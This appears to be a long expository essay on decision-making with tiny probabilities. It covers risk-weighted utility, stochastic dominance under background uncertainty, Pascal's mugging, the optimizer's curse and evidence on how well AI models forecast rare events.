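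Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. If a project makes misery less likely by some fixed amount, shifting that probability to good futures is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also argue that people won't all agree to stop having children, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would have to rely on means such as war or dangerous weapons. These could leave survivors in the kind of long, miserable future that the risk-averse person most wants to avoid.

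Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. He argues that if a choice could harm others, the person making it should lean toward the attitudes of the more cautious people it affects. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that today's choices influence which people will exist and how cautious they will be, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Andreas Mogensen adds in *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future* (2022) that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes when the population can vary.

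These replies answer the proposal to hasten extinction well, but they don't restore the simple case for preventing it. A risk-averse advisor would have to ask what kind of future a project makes more likely, and favour projects that would make the future better if humanity survives over those that only make survival more probable. Risk aversion also gives small chances of very bad outcomes more influence, while giving small chances of very good ones less. The advice would therefore depend heavily on the one-in-ten-million chance of lasting misery, a number that Pettigrew stipulates and nobody knows how to measure.

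### Weights that depend on the stakes

If utility equals lives, multiplying every payoff by a million never changes how Buchak's rule ranks the options. *Rational risk-aversion* (Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, 2024) objects that a reasonable person might treat risk differently when gambling for millions than for loose change.

They also object that the rule violates Betweenness, the principle that someone who finds two options equally good should find a random choice between them just as good. With r(p) = p², saving 25 people for certain is as good as a 50 percent chance of saving 100. But flipping a coin to choose between them is worth only 18.75 lives, so the advisor would rather save 19 people for certain than flip the coin.

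Bottomley and Williamson defend weighted-linear utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its value and not on its rank. If w is the weighting function, a prospect is worth

[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

Suppose outcomes have a weight of 1 up to a million people saved. Beyond that, the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the number saved, so saving ten million has a weight of one tenth. The foundation's long shot is then worth a thousandth of a life, and a larger prize can't make a one-in-a-billion chance worth more. Yet saving ten trillion people for certain is worth ten trillion lives, because the weight cancels out when there is only one outcome. The rule can therefore avoid fanaticism about gains without capping value. Bottomley and Williamson address that dispute directly in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

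The weights have to be chosen carefully. If they shrink more slowly than the prizes grow, any long shot becomes worth taking if its prize is large enough. If they shrink faster, adding to an already enormous prize can make a long shot worse.

The trilemma of Beckstead and Thomas applies even to well-chosen weights. With the weights above, the advisor would rather save a billion people for certain than have a 99.9 percent chance of saving any number, however large. The weights also make it extremely cautious about losses. In the small-danger version, if outcomes are the total number of people who survive, the advisor would sacrifice about 99 billion of the ten trillion to remove the one-in-a-billion danger, while the advisor with r(p) = p² would sacrifice at most 20,000.

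### Paying to avoid an opportunity

Both theories give up the independence axiom, which exposes their followers to money pumps. Suppose a relief programme will save 1,000 people. There is an 11 percent chance of getting the option to swap this for a gamble that has a 10 in 11 chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody.

An advisor with r(p) = p² would take the gamble if the opportunity arose, because the gamble would then be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,650 lives. Looking ahead, however, the advisor sees a programme with a 1 percent chance of saving nobody, an 89 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance of saving 2,000, which is worth only 990 lives. So if someone offers to rule out the gamble in advance, but doing so means saving 995 people instead of 1,000, the advisor accepts. Five people die unnecessarily, since the advisor could have saved all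 1,000 for certain by turning the gamble down.

A defender of Buchak can say that the advisor's view changes because its situation changes. At the start, the gamble would make a certain outcome uncertain, but once the opportunity arises, the gamble is attractive by itself. Someone who cares about a gamble's overall spread of outcomes should expect such changes. This defence explains the two preferences, but it doesn't show that giving up five lives is sensible.

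Buchak has a more specific answer to a related complaint, that risk-averse agents sometimes refuse free information. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report it, Buchak replies that even free information might be misleading. They doubt that this covers cases in which the agent gains a useful new ability. In their example, there is a 70 percent chance that civilizations on two planets will both become utopias; otherwise, both will become dystopias. A risk-averse humanity considers this gamble unacceptable and plans to end its own civilization. If it waits, there is a 50 percent chance that it will also become able to prevent civilization on the other planet. If r(p) = p², each utopia is worth 100 and each dystopia is worth −100, then ending its own civilization now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Humanity would therefore give up a chance to prevent what it regards as an unacceptable risk,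 although the new ability couldn't mislead anyone.

The advisor could avoid the loss in the relief programme by planning to turn the gamble down and sticking to that plan. This is easier to accept than the equivalent plan under tail discounting, because it only requires the advisor to save 1,000 people for certain instead of taking a good gamble.

But an advisor that evaluates whole plans must also evaluate its advice to all its clients together. Suppose many foundations face independent versions of the small-chance case, and the advisor applies r(p) = p² to the total number of lives saved. It recommends the safe bet to all of them if there are 200 million and the long shot to all of them if there are 300 million. It switches at about 250 million, where the chance that at least one long shot succeeds is 22 percent. Under tail discounting, it switches where that chance is 1 in 8,000.

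## Ruling out only options that are worse at every level (stochastic dominance)

So far, an advisor has needed a ceiling on utility, a threshold for probabilities or a special weighting of risk to turn down a long shot, and each of these is open to dispute. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to do without all three by proposing that an agent may choose any option unless an available alternative stochastically dominates it.

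One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads.

| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

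The tails ticket dominates, even though its owner will wish they had the heads ticket if the coin lands heads. It is hard to argue for the heads ticket, because the tails ticket gives at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more. Which side of the coin pays also shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the winnings, and if the tails ticket paid out on heads instead, it would be at least as good as the heads ticket however the coin fell.

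Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both satisfy dominance, and Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that doesn't. The crudest form of probability discounting is an exception, since it picks the worse of Kosonen's two lotteries. Even prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, was revised largely because the original version allowed violations of dominance.

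*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) describes dominance as a partial order, which means that it ranks only some pairs of options, so the principle leaves many choices unsettled. The paper also proves that a dominating option has at least as high an expected value as its rival. But an option with a higher expected value doesn't always dominate, as the foundation's small-chance version illustrates.

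| Chance of saving at least | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100% | 1 in 10⁹ |
| 2,000 people | 100% | 1 in 10⁹ |
| 2,001 people | 0% | 1 in 10⁹ |
| 10¹³ people | 0% | 1 in 10⁹ |

Neither option dominates, because the safe bet is more likely to reach the lower levels and the long shot is more likely to reach the higher ones. The theory therefore lets the foundation choose either. But it would also let the foundation prefer a 51 percent chance of saving ten people to a 50 percent chance of saving a thousand, which looks like a clear mistake.

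### Adding the rest of the world

The table counts only the people the grant saves. Someone who cares about how much good the world contains should compare totals that include the good the grant can't affect, and nobody knows how much of that there is. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty and assumes that it is independent of both the choice and its outcome.

Someone can do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two people or cause one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates. We can then ask, for any level of total value x, how the gamble changes the chance of reaching it.

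- The gamble helps if the background falls short of x by no more than two lives and the gamble succeeds. The probability of this is half the chance that the background lies in that two-life band.
- The gamble hurts if the background reaches x with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. The probability of this is half the chance that the background lies in that one-life band.

If the background is spread so widely that neighbouring totals are about equally likely, the two-life band is about twice as likely as the one-life band, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x. If this holds for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

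Dominance is most likely to fail at very low totals, where the one-life band lies closer to the centre of the distribution and so may be much more likely per life than the other band. The gamble still dominates if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives. A wide enough background meets this condition if its tails are exponential or heavier, meaning that the probability of more extreme totals shrinks by no more than a fixed factor per life.

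Background uncertainty doesn't have to be very wide to constrain ordinary choices. Tarsney considers a background value that is 95 percent likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre, and varies the chance of saving the two people while keeping the 50 percent chance of one death. Expected value favours the gamble once the chance of success passes 25 percent, and dominance requires taking it from about 25.2 percent. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, expected value favours it from 0.025 percent, but dominance requires taking it only from about 0.3 percent. Dominance therefore leaves an agent much freer to decline a gamble that relies on a small chance of saving many people.

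### The calculation for the foundation

In the small-chance version, the safe bet lifts the total to x whenever the background falls short by no more than 2,000 lives. The long shot does so whenever the background falls short by no more than 10¹³ lives, but only if it succeeds. The long shot therefore dominates if, for every x,

10⁻⁹ × (chance of falling short by up to 10¹³) ≥ (chance of falling short by up to 2,000).

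In Tarsney's illustrations, the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. Its density at a distance w from the centre is e^(−|w|/S)/(2S), where the scale S sets its width. Half the probability lies within about 0.69 × S of the centre.

For any x at or below the centre, the chance of falling short by up to d lives is ½e^(x/S) × (1 − e^(−d/S)), with x measured from the centre. The factor ½e^(x/S) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

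10⁻⁹ × (1 − e^(−10¹³/S)) ≥ 1 − e^(−2,000/S).

Above the centre, the condition is easier for the long shot to meet, because its much wider band extends back towards the most likely totals. So this inequality alone determines whether the long shot stochastically dominates.

| Scale of the background (S) | Left side ÷ right side | What dominance requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ lives | 0.0000005 | Nothing |
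| 10¹⁰ lives | 0.005 | Nothing |
| 10¹² lives | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 2.01 × 10¹² lives | 1 | Turning point |
| 10¹³ lives | 3.2 | Long shot |
| 10¹⁴ lives | 4.8 | Long shot |

As S grows, the ratio approaches five, the ratio of the two expected values. The safe bet doesn't dominate at any scale, because an option can't dominate one with a higher expected value.

Tarsney also proves two general theorems that don't depend on the exact shape of the background. The first gives a sufficient condition for dominance, which is met here once S exceeds about 6.2 × 10¹². The second gives a necessary condition, which fails here whenever S is below 10¹². The exact threshold lies between these two values.

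The results are similar in the other two versions of the case. In the small-danger version, paying to remove the danger starts to dominate at the same scale, about 2 × 10¹² lives. In the small-shift version, the long shot starts to dominate at about 10¹² lives.

### Why bounded utility changes its answer at the same point

An advisor with the CARA utility function, 1 − e^(−x/B), also switched from the safe bet to the long shot at about 2 × 10¹² lives. The match looks like a coincidence, because the number measured how fast utility levels off in that case, while here it measures how little the advisor knows about the rest of the world.

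It comes from the exponential shape of the lower tail. Suppose a grant saves X lives. The total falls below some low level x if the background is below x − X, which has probability ½e^((x − X)/S). Averaged over the grant's possible results, this is ½e^(x/S) multiplied by the average of e^(−X/S). At low levels, the grant with the lower average of e^(−X/S) is therefore better. A CARA advisor ranks grants by the same average, with B in place of S. The long shot compares more favorably at higher levels, so it dominates exactly when a CARA advisor whose B equals S would choose it.

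The two views can still disagree. A CARA advisor can keep B at a million whatever it thinks about distant galaxies, and it still prefers the safe bet if it evaluates the grant alone. If it applies its function to the world's total value and S is 10¹³, it can no longer rank the two options. An advisor that applies an S-shaped function to the total can still rank them, because that function has a floor. Against this background, it must choose the long shot, however low the ceiling. An advisor that applies Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² to the total must also choose the long shot, though the same rule heavily favoured the safe bet when applied only to the lives saved.

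### Which long shots remain optional

For a sure gain of s lives and a chance p of saving a lives, the general condition is p × (1 − e^(−a/S)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/S). When the sure gain and the prize are both small compared with the background, this is approximately pa ≥ s, the expected value test. If the sure gain is small but the prize is instead far larger than the background, the condition is approximately p ≥ s/S, and the size of the prize no longer matters.

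With S = 10¹³, an advisor makes a mistake if it saves 2,000 people for certain instead of taking a chance above 2 in 10 billion at a large enough prize. Below that probability, it may decline a prize of any size. A user can't change this by promising a larger prize, so the rule offers some protection against Pascal's mugging, at least when the stated probability is small enough.

The threshold also differs from Buffon's and Monton's. It rises with the sure gain, so a chance that would justify giving up the certain rescue of one person may not justify giving up the certain rescue of a thousand. It applies to the combined chance of all the good outcomes, so an advisor can't make a vaccine grant worthless by describing its results more precisely.

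The number of clients also makes no difference if their gambles are independent and the background is Laplace. A million long shots dominate a million safe bets if and only if one long shot dominates one safe bet, because the low-level test raises the factor on each side to the millionth power, which can't reverse the comparison. But under tail discounting and risk weighting, the advice to each foundation changed once enough others were asking.

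Tarsney has since applied the result to a donor who could spend $3,500 on saving one life or on reducing the risk of extinction. Published estimates imply that the second option has between about a 1 in 10¹⁵ and a 4 in 10¹² chance of both preventing a catastrophe and leading to an astronomically good future. For that option to dominate, the background uncertainty would need to be at least about 3 × 10¹¹ lives wide on the optimistic estimate and about 7 × 10¹⁴ on the pessimistic one. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour the extinction work. But dominance wouldn't require anyone to avoid restaurants for life in case they unknowingly carry a pathogen that could end humanity, because the chance is too small relative to the sacrifice, however much is at stake.

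### How wide the background really is

An advisor that relies on this result needs an estimate of S, and the foundation's choice depends on whether that estimate is above or below two trillion lives. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney suggests a billion lives as a conservative minimum for the width and argues that the real figure is probably much larger. If the background were only a billion lives wide, the foundation would be free to take the safe bet.

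Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. Even someone with no idea whether those lives were good or bad overall would be uncertain about only a few hundred billion lives' worth of value, which isn't enough. Including animals could make the uncertainty large enough. Vertebrates have existed for hundreds of millions of years, with at least trillions alive at a time. If each counts for even one ten-thousandth as much as a person, uncertainty about their welfare spans far more than two trillion lives' worth of value. So whether the foundation is obliged to back the long shot may depend on how uncertain it is about whether prehistoric animals such as fish had good lives, and about whether their welfare matters.

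The thickness of the tails is also uncertain. A normal distribution (a bell curve) has tails too thin for exact dominance. If its standard deviation is 10¹⁴ lives, the long shot is more likely to reach every level except those more than about 50 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of a total that low is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, yet that exception is enough to prevent dominance. It seems odd for what a theory requires to depend on such a remote possibility when the theory leaves extreme long shots optional.

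Tarsney replies that thin tails would require an agent to distinguish between nearly identical, enormous totals with ever more confidence, which it has no evidence to justify. Tarsney also argues that an agent unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates. The average inherits the heaviest tails among them, so any credence in exponential or heavier tails is enough to give it such tails. The size of the universe is a plausible source of heavy tails, because nobody has found an upper limit to it. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently discovered the effect of background risk in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Their results suggest that a background almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution can produce this effect.

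These replies deal fairly well with the tails, but averaging across views can make the problem of width worse. The long shot can't dominate if the background has more than about a 1 in 10⁹ chance of falling within some band of 2,000 lives. Suppose the advisor gives a 20 percent chance to the view that only human lives count and that there are none beyond Earth. Suppose also that, on that view, its uncertainty is spread evenly over a range of 200 billion lives. Each band of 2,000 lives in that range then has a probability of at least 2 in 10⁹, so the long shot no longer dominates, however wide the background is on every other view.

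A one-in-a-million chance would pass this test easily, so the argument from background uncertainty is much more secure for a moderately small chance than for one as small as the foundation's. Heavier tails don't necessarily strengthen it. When Tarsney replaces the exponential tails in the 2,000-life gamble with much heavier ones of about the same width, the lowest chance at which dominance requires taking the gamble rises from 0.3 to 0.95 percent.

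### Advice that depends on distant galaxies

A trustee might reasonably object that uncertainty about life in other galaxies should not affect whom the foundation saves. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 more happy years for certain or a 10 percent chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable.

Now suppose he also has a magic box. After he chooses, it will add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his total, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching 100, or any other total. It seems he should now gamble. For someone who wants there to be as much welfare as possible, wherever it occurs, the uncertain amount of welfare in distant galaxies has the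 same effect as the box.

The story is persuasive about Methuselah because all the years are his, so good years from the box make up for the ones he loses on the gamble. But nothing that happens in another galaxy compensates the 2,000 people whom the foundation leaves to die. A foundation that wants the best total can accept Tarsney's analogy. One that cares about what its own grant achieves has no reason to add the background, and without the background neither option dominates.

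Even Methuselah is required to take the gamble only while he doesn't know the number in the box. If he could open the box before choosing, he would be free to take the 100 years whatever number he found. Wilkinson's Indus Valley example raises the same difficulty. Tarsney's defence is that an agent has to choose with the information it has, and on that information the gamble offers better odds at every level.

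### When neither option dominates

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance, because dominance cannot rank two options when neither dominates, but accepts it as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Some of these cases matter to the debate about long shots. If one option has a 1 percent chance of an infinite good and another has a 10 percent chance, with the same modest result otherwise, both have infinite expected value, so a maximizer has no reason to prefer either, but the second dominates. Similarly, a St. Petersburg game with one extra life added to every prize dominates the original, although both have infinite expected value.

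Tarsney considers it an advantage that dominance permits either choice in extreme cases, since the intuition about most long shots is that one may decline them, not that accepting them is irrational. This defends dominance better as a theory of rationality than as a default for an advisor. A foundation choosing between two grants has to make one of them, and "either is permissible" doesn't tell it which. An advisor could at least explain that the answer depends on how much risk the foundation is willing to take, which is more honest than presenting one attitude to risk as the only rational one.

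Tarsney also allows a more modest use of the result, as an addition to expected utility theory. An advisor could first discard every dominated option and then apply another rule to the rest. This would stop an advisor with a cautious utility function from rejecting good gambles at moderate odds when the background uncertainty is wide enough. But the second rule would still decide the most extreme cases. If that rule were to maximize expected value, the advisor would recommend every long shot that dominance had left optional.

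## When a tiny probability cannot be trusted

All four rules take the foundation's 1 in 10⁹ as given, but a small error in that figure can change the recommendation. Hardly anyone can tell 1 in 10⁹ from 1 in 10¹⁰ by judgement alone. Yet if the true chance were 1 in 10¹⁰, the long shot would save only 1,000 people in expectation, and even an expected value maximizer would take the safe bet.

### An offer that outbids any fixed doubt

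In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

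Yudkowsky posed this as a problem for an AI that follows a formal version of Occam's razor, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. The chance that the stranger will kill those people if the AI does pay could offset the threat, but even the slightest imbalance between the two possibilities would outweigh everything else the AI cares about.

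*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly answers that the mugger is much less likely to keep such a large promise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 10¹⁸ happy days. That offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

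Pascal's mistake is to assign the same probability to promises of every size. If he always assigns probability p to the promise being kept, and paying costs c, any promise larger than c/p will persuade him to pay. Adding zeros to the foundation's payoff persuades an expected value maximizer for the same reason.

### Doubt that grows with the promise

Pascal's first answer suggests assigning lower probabilities to larger claims. If the probability of a claim about N lives is never more than C/N, for some constant C, then no offer has an expected value above C lives. A slower decline, such as 1/√N, isn't enough to cap the expected value, because the mugger can double it by promising four times as many lives.

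Suppose a user changes the foundation's payoff from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ lives. Under proportional doubt, the probability of the payoff falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², so the expected value stays at 10,000 lives. That is still higher than the expected value of the safe bet.

Limiting the expected value of each offer doesn't limit the total across all offers. Every prize in the St. Petersburg game is within the C/N limit, but the game's expected value is infinite. For the total to stay finite, the product of probability and value has to shrink fast enough as the stakes rise, as it does if the probability falls by two thirds each time the stakes double. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor don't guarantee this. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* cites a proof by Peter de Blanc that expected utility is undefined for an agent with unbounded utilities that considers every computable hypothesis.

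The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a reason for proportional doubt that doesn't depend on wanting to avoid muggers. If one person decides the fate of N people, someone picked at random from that world has only about a 1/N chance of being that person. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty and shows how it could go wrong. In its example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and when his victim refuses, he tears open the sky to prove his powers. Under this penalty, the victim must still refuse, because a brain malfunction will always be more likely than a one-in-a-googolplex claim being true. A physicist who applied the same penalty would have to reject well-confirmed equations for dark energy if they implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

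The penalty is easier to overcome when the stakes are only astronomical. Yudkowsky supposes that the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far will determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The prior probability of being in that position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, roughly the chance of guessing 226 coin flips correctly. Ordinary observation can provide enough evidence to outweigh a prior that low.

Suppose the claim that a project will save N lives has a prior probability of 1/N. Evidence that is R times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the probability to about R/N, as long as R/N is still small. The expected value is then about R lives, whatever N is. With this prior, the foundation's long shot began with a chance of 1 in 10¹³. To raise that to 1 in 10⁹, its supporters needed evidence 10,000 times more likely if the project can work than if it can't. An advisor could therefore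 ask how strong the evidence is and mostly ignore how many lives the applicant promises. Yudkowsky finds this an odd way to think but knows of no better prior.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the complaint that such priors are motivated reasoning because they make us disbelieve claims whose consequences we dislike. It replies that Occam's razor is also an assumption we adopt because we couldn't manage without it. Hanson's reason seems stronger, but it covers only claims about large numbers of people, so it gives no reason to doubt a mugger who threatens one victim with a googolplex years of pain.

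### The highest of many estimates

A foundation can be misled even without a mugger. Suppose it compares several speculative grants with the safe bet. The grants' true values average 1,000 lives, with a standard deviation of 500, and the foundation's estimates have random errors with the same standard deviation. Each estimate is unbiased, but the foundation looks for the highest one, which is likely to be too high.

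| Number of speculative grants | Highest estimate, on average | True value of that grant, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,088 | 1,544 |
| 100 | 2,773 | 1,887 |
| 1,000 | 3,292 | 2,146 |

Among 100 grants, the one with the highest estimate appears to be worth almost 800 more lives than the safe bet but is actually worth about 100 fewer. Grants reach the top of the list partly because they are good and partly because the foundation has overestimated them. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

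The correction is to move each estimate towards the average. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation s, the errors have standard deviation e, and both follow a normal distribution, then the best guess after seeing an estimate x is

m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

Here the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 2,773 becomes 1,887 and the foundation keeps the safe bet. A speculative grant would need a raw estimate above 3,000 to beat it.

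The curse is worse for long shots, because people misjudge tiny probabilities by factors of ten. Suppose 100 projects each have a 1 in 10¹² chance of saving 10¹³ people, so each is worth ten lives. If the errors in the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the highest estimate will typically be about 320 times too high. That project will seem to be worth 3,200 lives and will beat the safe bet.

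Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used the same kind of correction against Pascal's mugging. In his example, a person's experience suggests that the value of their actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the likely error in an estimate x is as large as x itself, the corrected value is x/(1 + x²). An estimate of 1 is corrected to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to only 0.001, so the mugger's offer becomes less valuable as the promised payoff grows.

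This depends heavily on the prior being a normal distribution, which gives a chance of only about 1 in 10²³ to anything more than ten standard deviations above the mean. Ordinary experience can't justify that much confidence, and someone who had it would overlook rare events of great importance. A heavier-tailed prior shrinks large estimates less. Nobody has a long enough record of one-in-a-billion projects to learn which prior is right.

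### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew attention to another source of error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster has a certain probability, that is the probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

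In the small-danger version of the foundation case, suppose a scientific argument implies a danger of 1 in 10⁹. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a danger of 1 in 10⁷. The total danger is then about a hundred times the original figure, and the expected loss rises from 10,000 lives to about a million.

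Expert calculations do go wrong in this way. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

A possible flaw can also make a long shot less attractive. In the small-shift version, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the case for the grant is mistaken and the project would lower the ten trillion people's chance of survival by one in a million. That possibility lowers their overall chance by 10⁻⁹, which cancels the whole benefit. Anyone who relies on such a small benefit has to be extremely confident that the project won't do harm.

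*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue along similar lines. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how much this would help Pascal avoid future muggings.

### Small risks that deserve attention

Proportional doubt does not justify dismissing every small probability. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, but pilots train for engine failure and plan for it before each take-off. Insurers use long records to price the risk of house fires and early deaths. In a close election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result may be between 1/n and 10/n. But the number of people who benefit from a better government grows with n, so voting can be worthwhile even in a very large country.

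Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe also use the foundation's figure. Their certification rules are meant to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to about one per billion flight hours. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If three systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 10⁹. But that number is far too low if the systems share a power supply. Whether this figure or the foundation's is credible depends on how it was reached.

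In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that two gambles with the same expected value can call for different choices. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for the same change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer. A probability threshold can't separate the two gambles if their probabilities are similar.

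Kaczmarek first suggests ignoring outcomes that would force us to revise our picture of the world too much, especially the laws of nature. But physicists have rival theories, and what is normal on one may be impossible on another. If a device built in a garage would destroy the world on one of two equally credible theories, its owner shouldn't switch it on. So Kaczmarek settles on a narrower rule that we may ignore an outcome if it can happen only on theories to which we give very little credence, both individually and combined. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits the theories we already accept, while interdimensional magic doesn't.

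This still requires a threshold, but for theories instead of outcomes. It deals well with muggers who claim to be wizards, but less well with those who don't rely on magic. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. The foundation's long shot may be closer to this case. A project to track asteroids could base its probability on observed orbits, but a project to influence the politics of the far future might base its probability only on a story in which each step is possible.

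### Where an advisor's numbers come from

If a user sets the foundation case as an exercise, the AI model should accept the 1 in 10⁹ and calculate, but it should check the same figure if it appears in a real application. The user also chooses which possibilities to mention, and may leave out every way the project could do harm.

A model can create the same problem on its own. Suppose it breaks a project into ten steps and guesses that each has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. The product is about 1 in 10⁹, which looks like the result of careful analysis. With guesses of 1 in 10, the long shot would be worth 1,000 lives, less than the safe bet, but with guesses of 1 in 5, it would be worth a million. Few people could defend one of these guesses over the others. A model can also produce a thousand proposals in the time a person needs for one, which makes the optimizer's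 curse more severe if it recommends the highest-scoring one.

Few tests show how well models estimate rare events, and they stop far short of 1 in 10⁹. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in cities from an open-source version of SimCity. The researchers paused each city and ran it forward 1,000 times with different random seeds to get a good estimate of each event's true probability. On 940 questions about events with a probability of at most 5 percent, the true probability averaged 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. In a strategy game, their average forecasts ranged from 13 to 34 percent for events whose true probability averaged 2 percent. More capable models overestimated less in the city game. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available, so the models might do better with more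 time to think.

Some overestimation is unavoidable in a test like this. Two cities might look identical in the report a model reads, though a flood has a 1 percent chance in one and a 21 percent chance in the other. A forecast of 11 percent for both is well calibrated, but a test of only rare events will include just the first city and count the forecast as far too high. This may partly explain why *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models reasonably well calibrated for events with less than a 10 percent chance.

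Simulations could test much smaller probabilities. One run of ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds, so a billion runs from one starting point would take a thousand processor cores about 31 hours.

Training on ordinary forecasts is unlikely to help with probabilities this small. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that rewarding models for accurate probabilities improved their calibration and led them to give low probabilities more often. But under one common reward, the Brier score, the average penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A model that answers one in a million when the truth is one in a billion loses only about 10⁻¹² points on average, yet it overstates the long shot's expected value a thousandfold.

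Adjusting a model's answers afterwards is risky too. Models' probabilities tend to be too close to 50 percent, so one standard correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3. This lowers 30 percent to 19 percent, but it reduces 1 in 10⁹ to about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵, which makes the foundation's long shot worth less than a hundredth of a life. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that this correction made forecasts slightly less accurate even on ordinary questions.

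Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median was 10 percent. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the same range for AI researchers was 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys. So if a foundation asked five models about its long shot, all five might repeat the same guess from their training data.

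AI models' estimates can also match those of human experts without anyone knowing whether the experts are right. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, though some implied that AI helps attackers less as it becomes able to do harder tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as a major unsolved problem.

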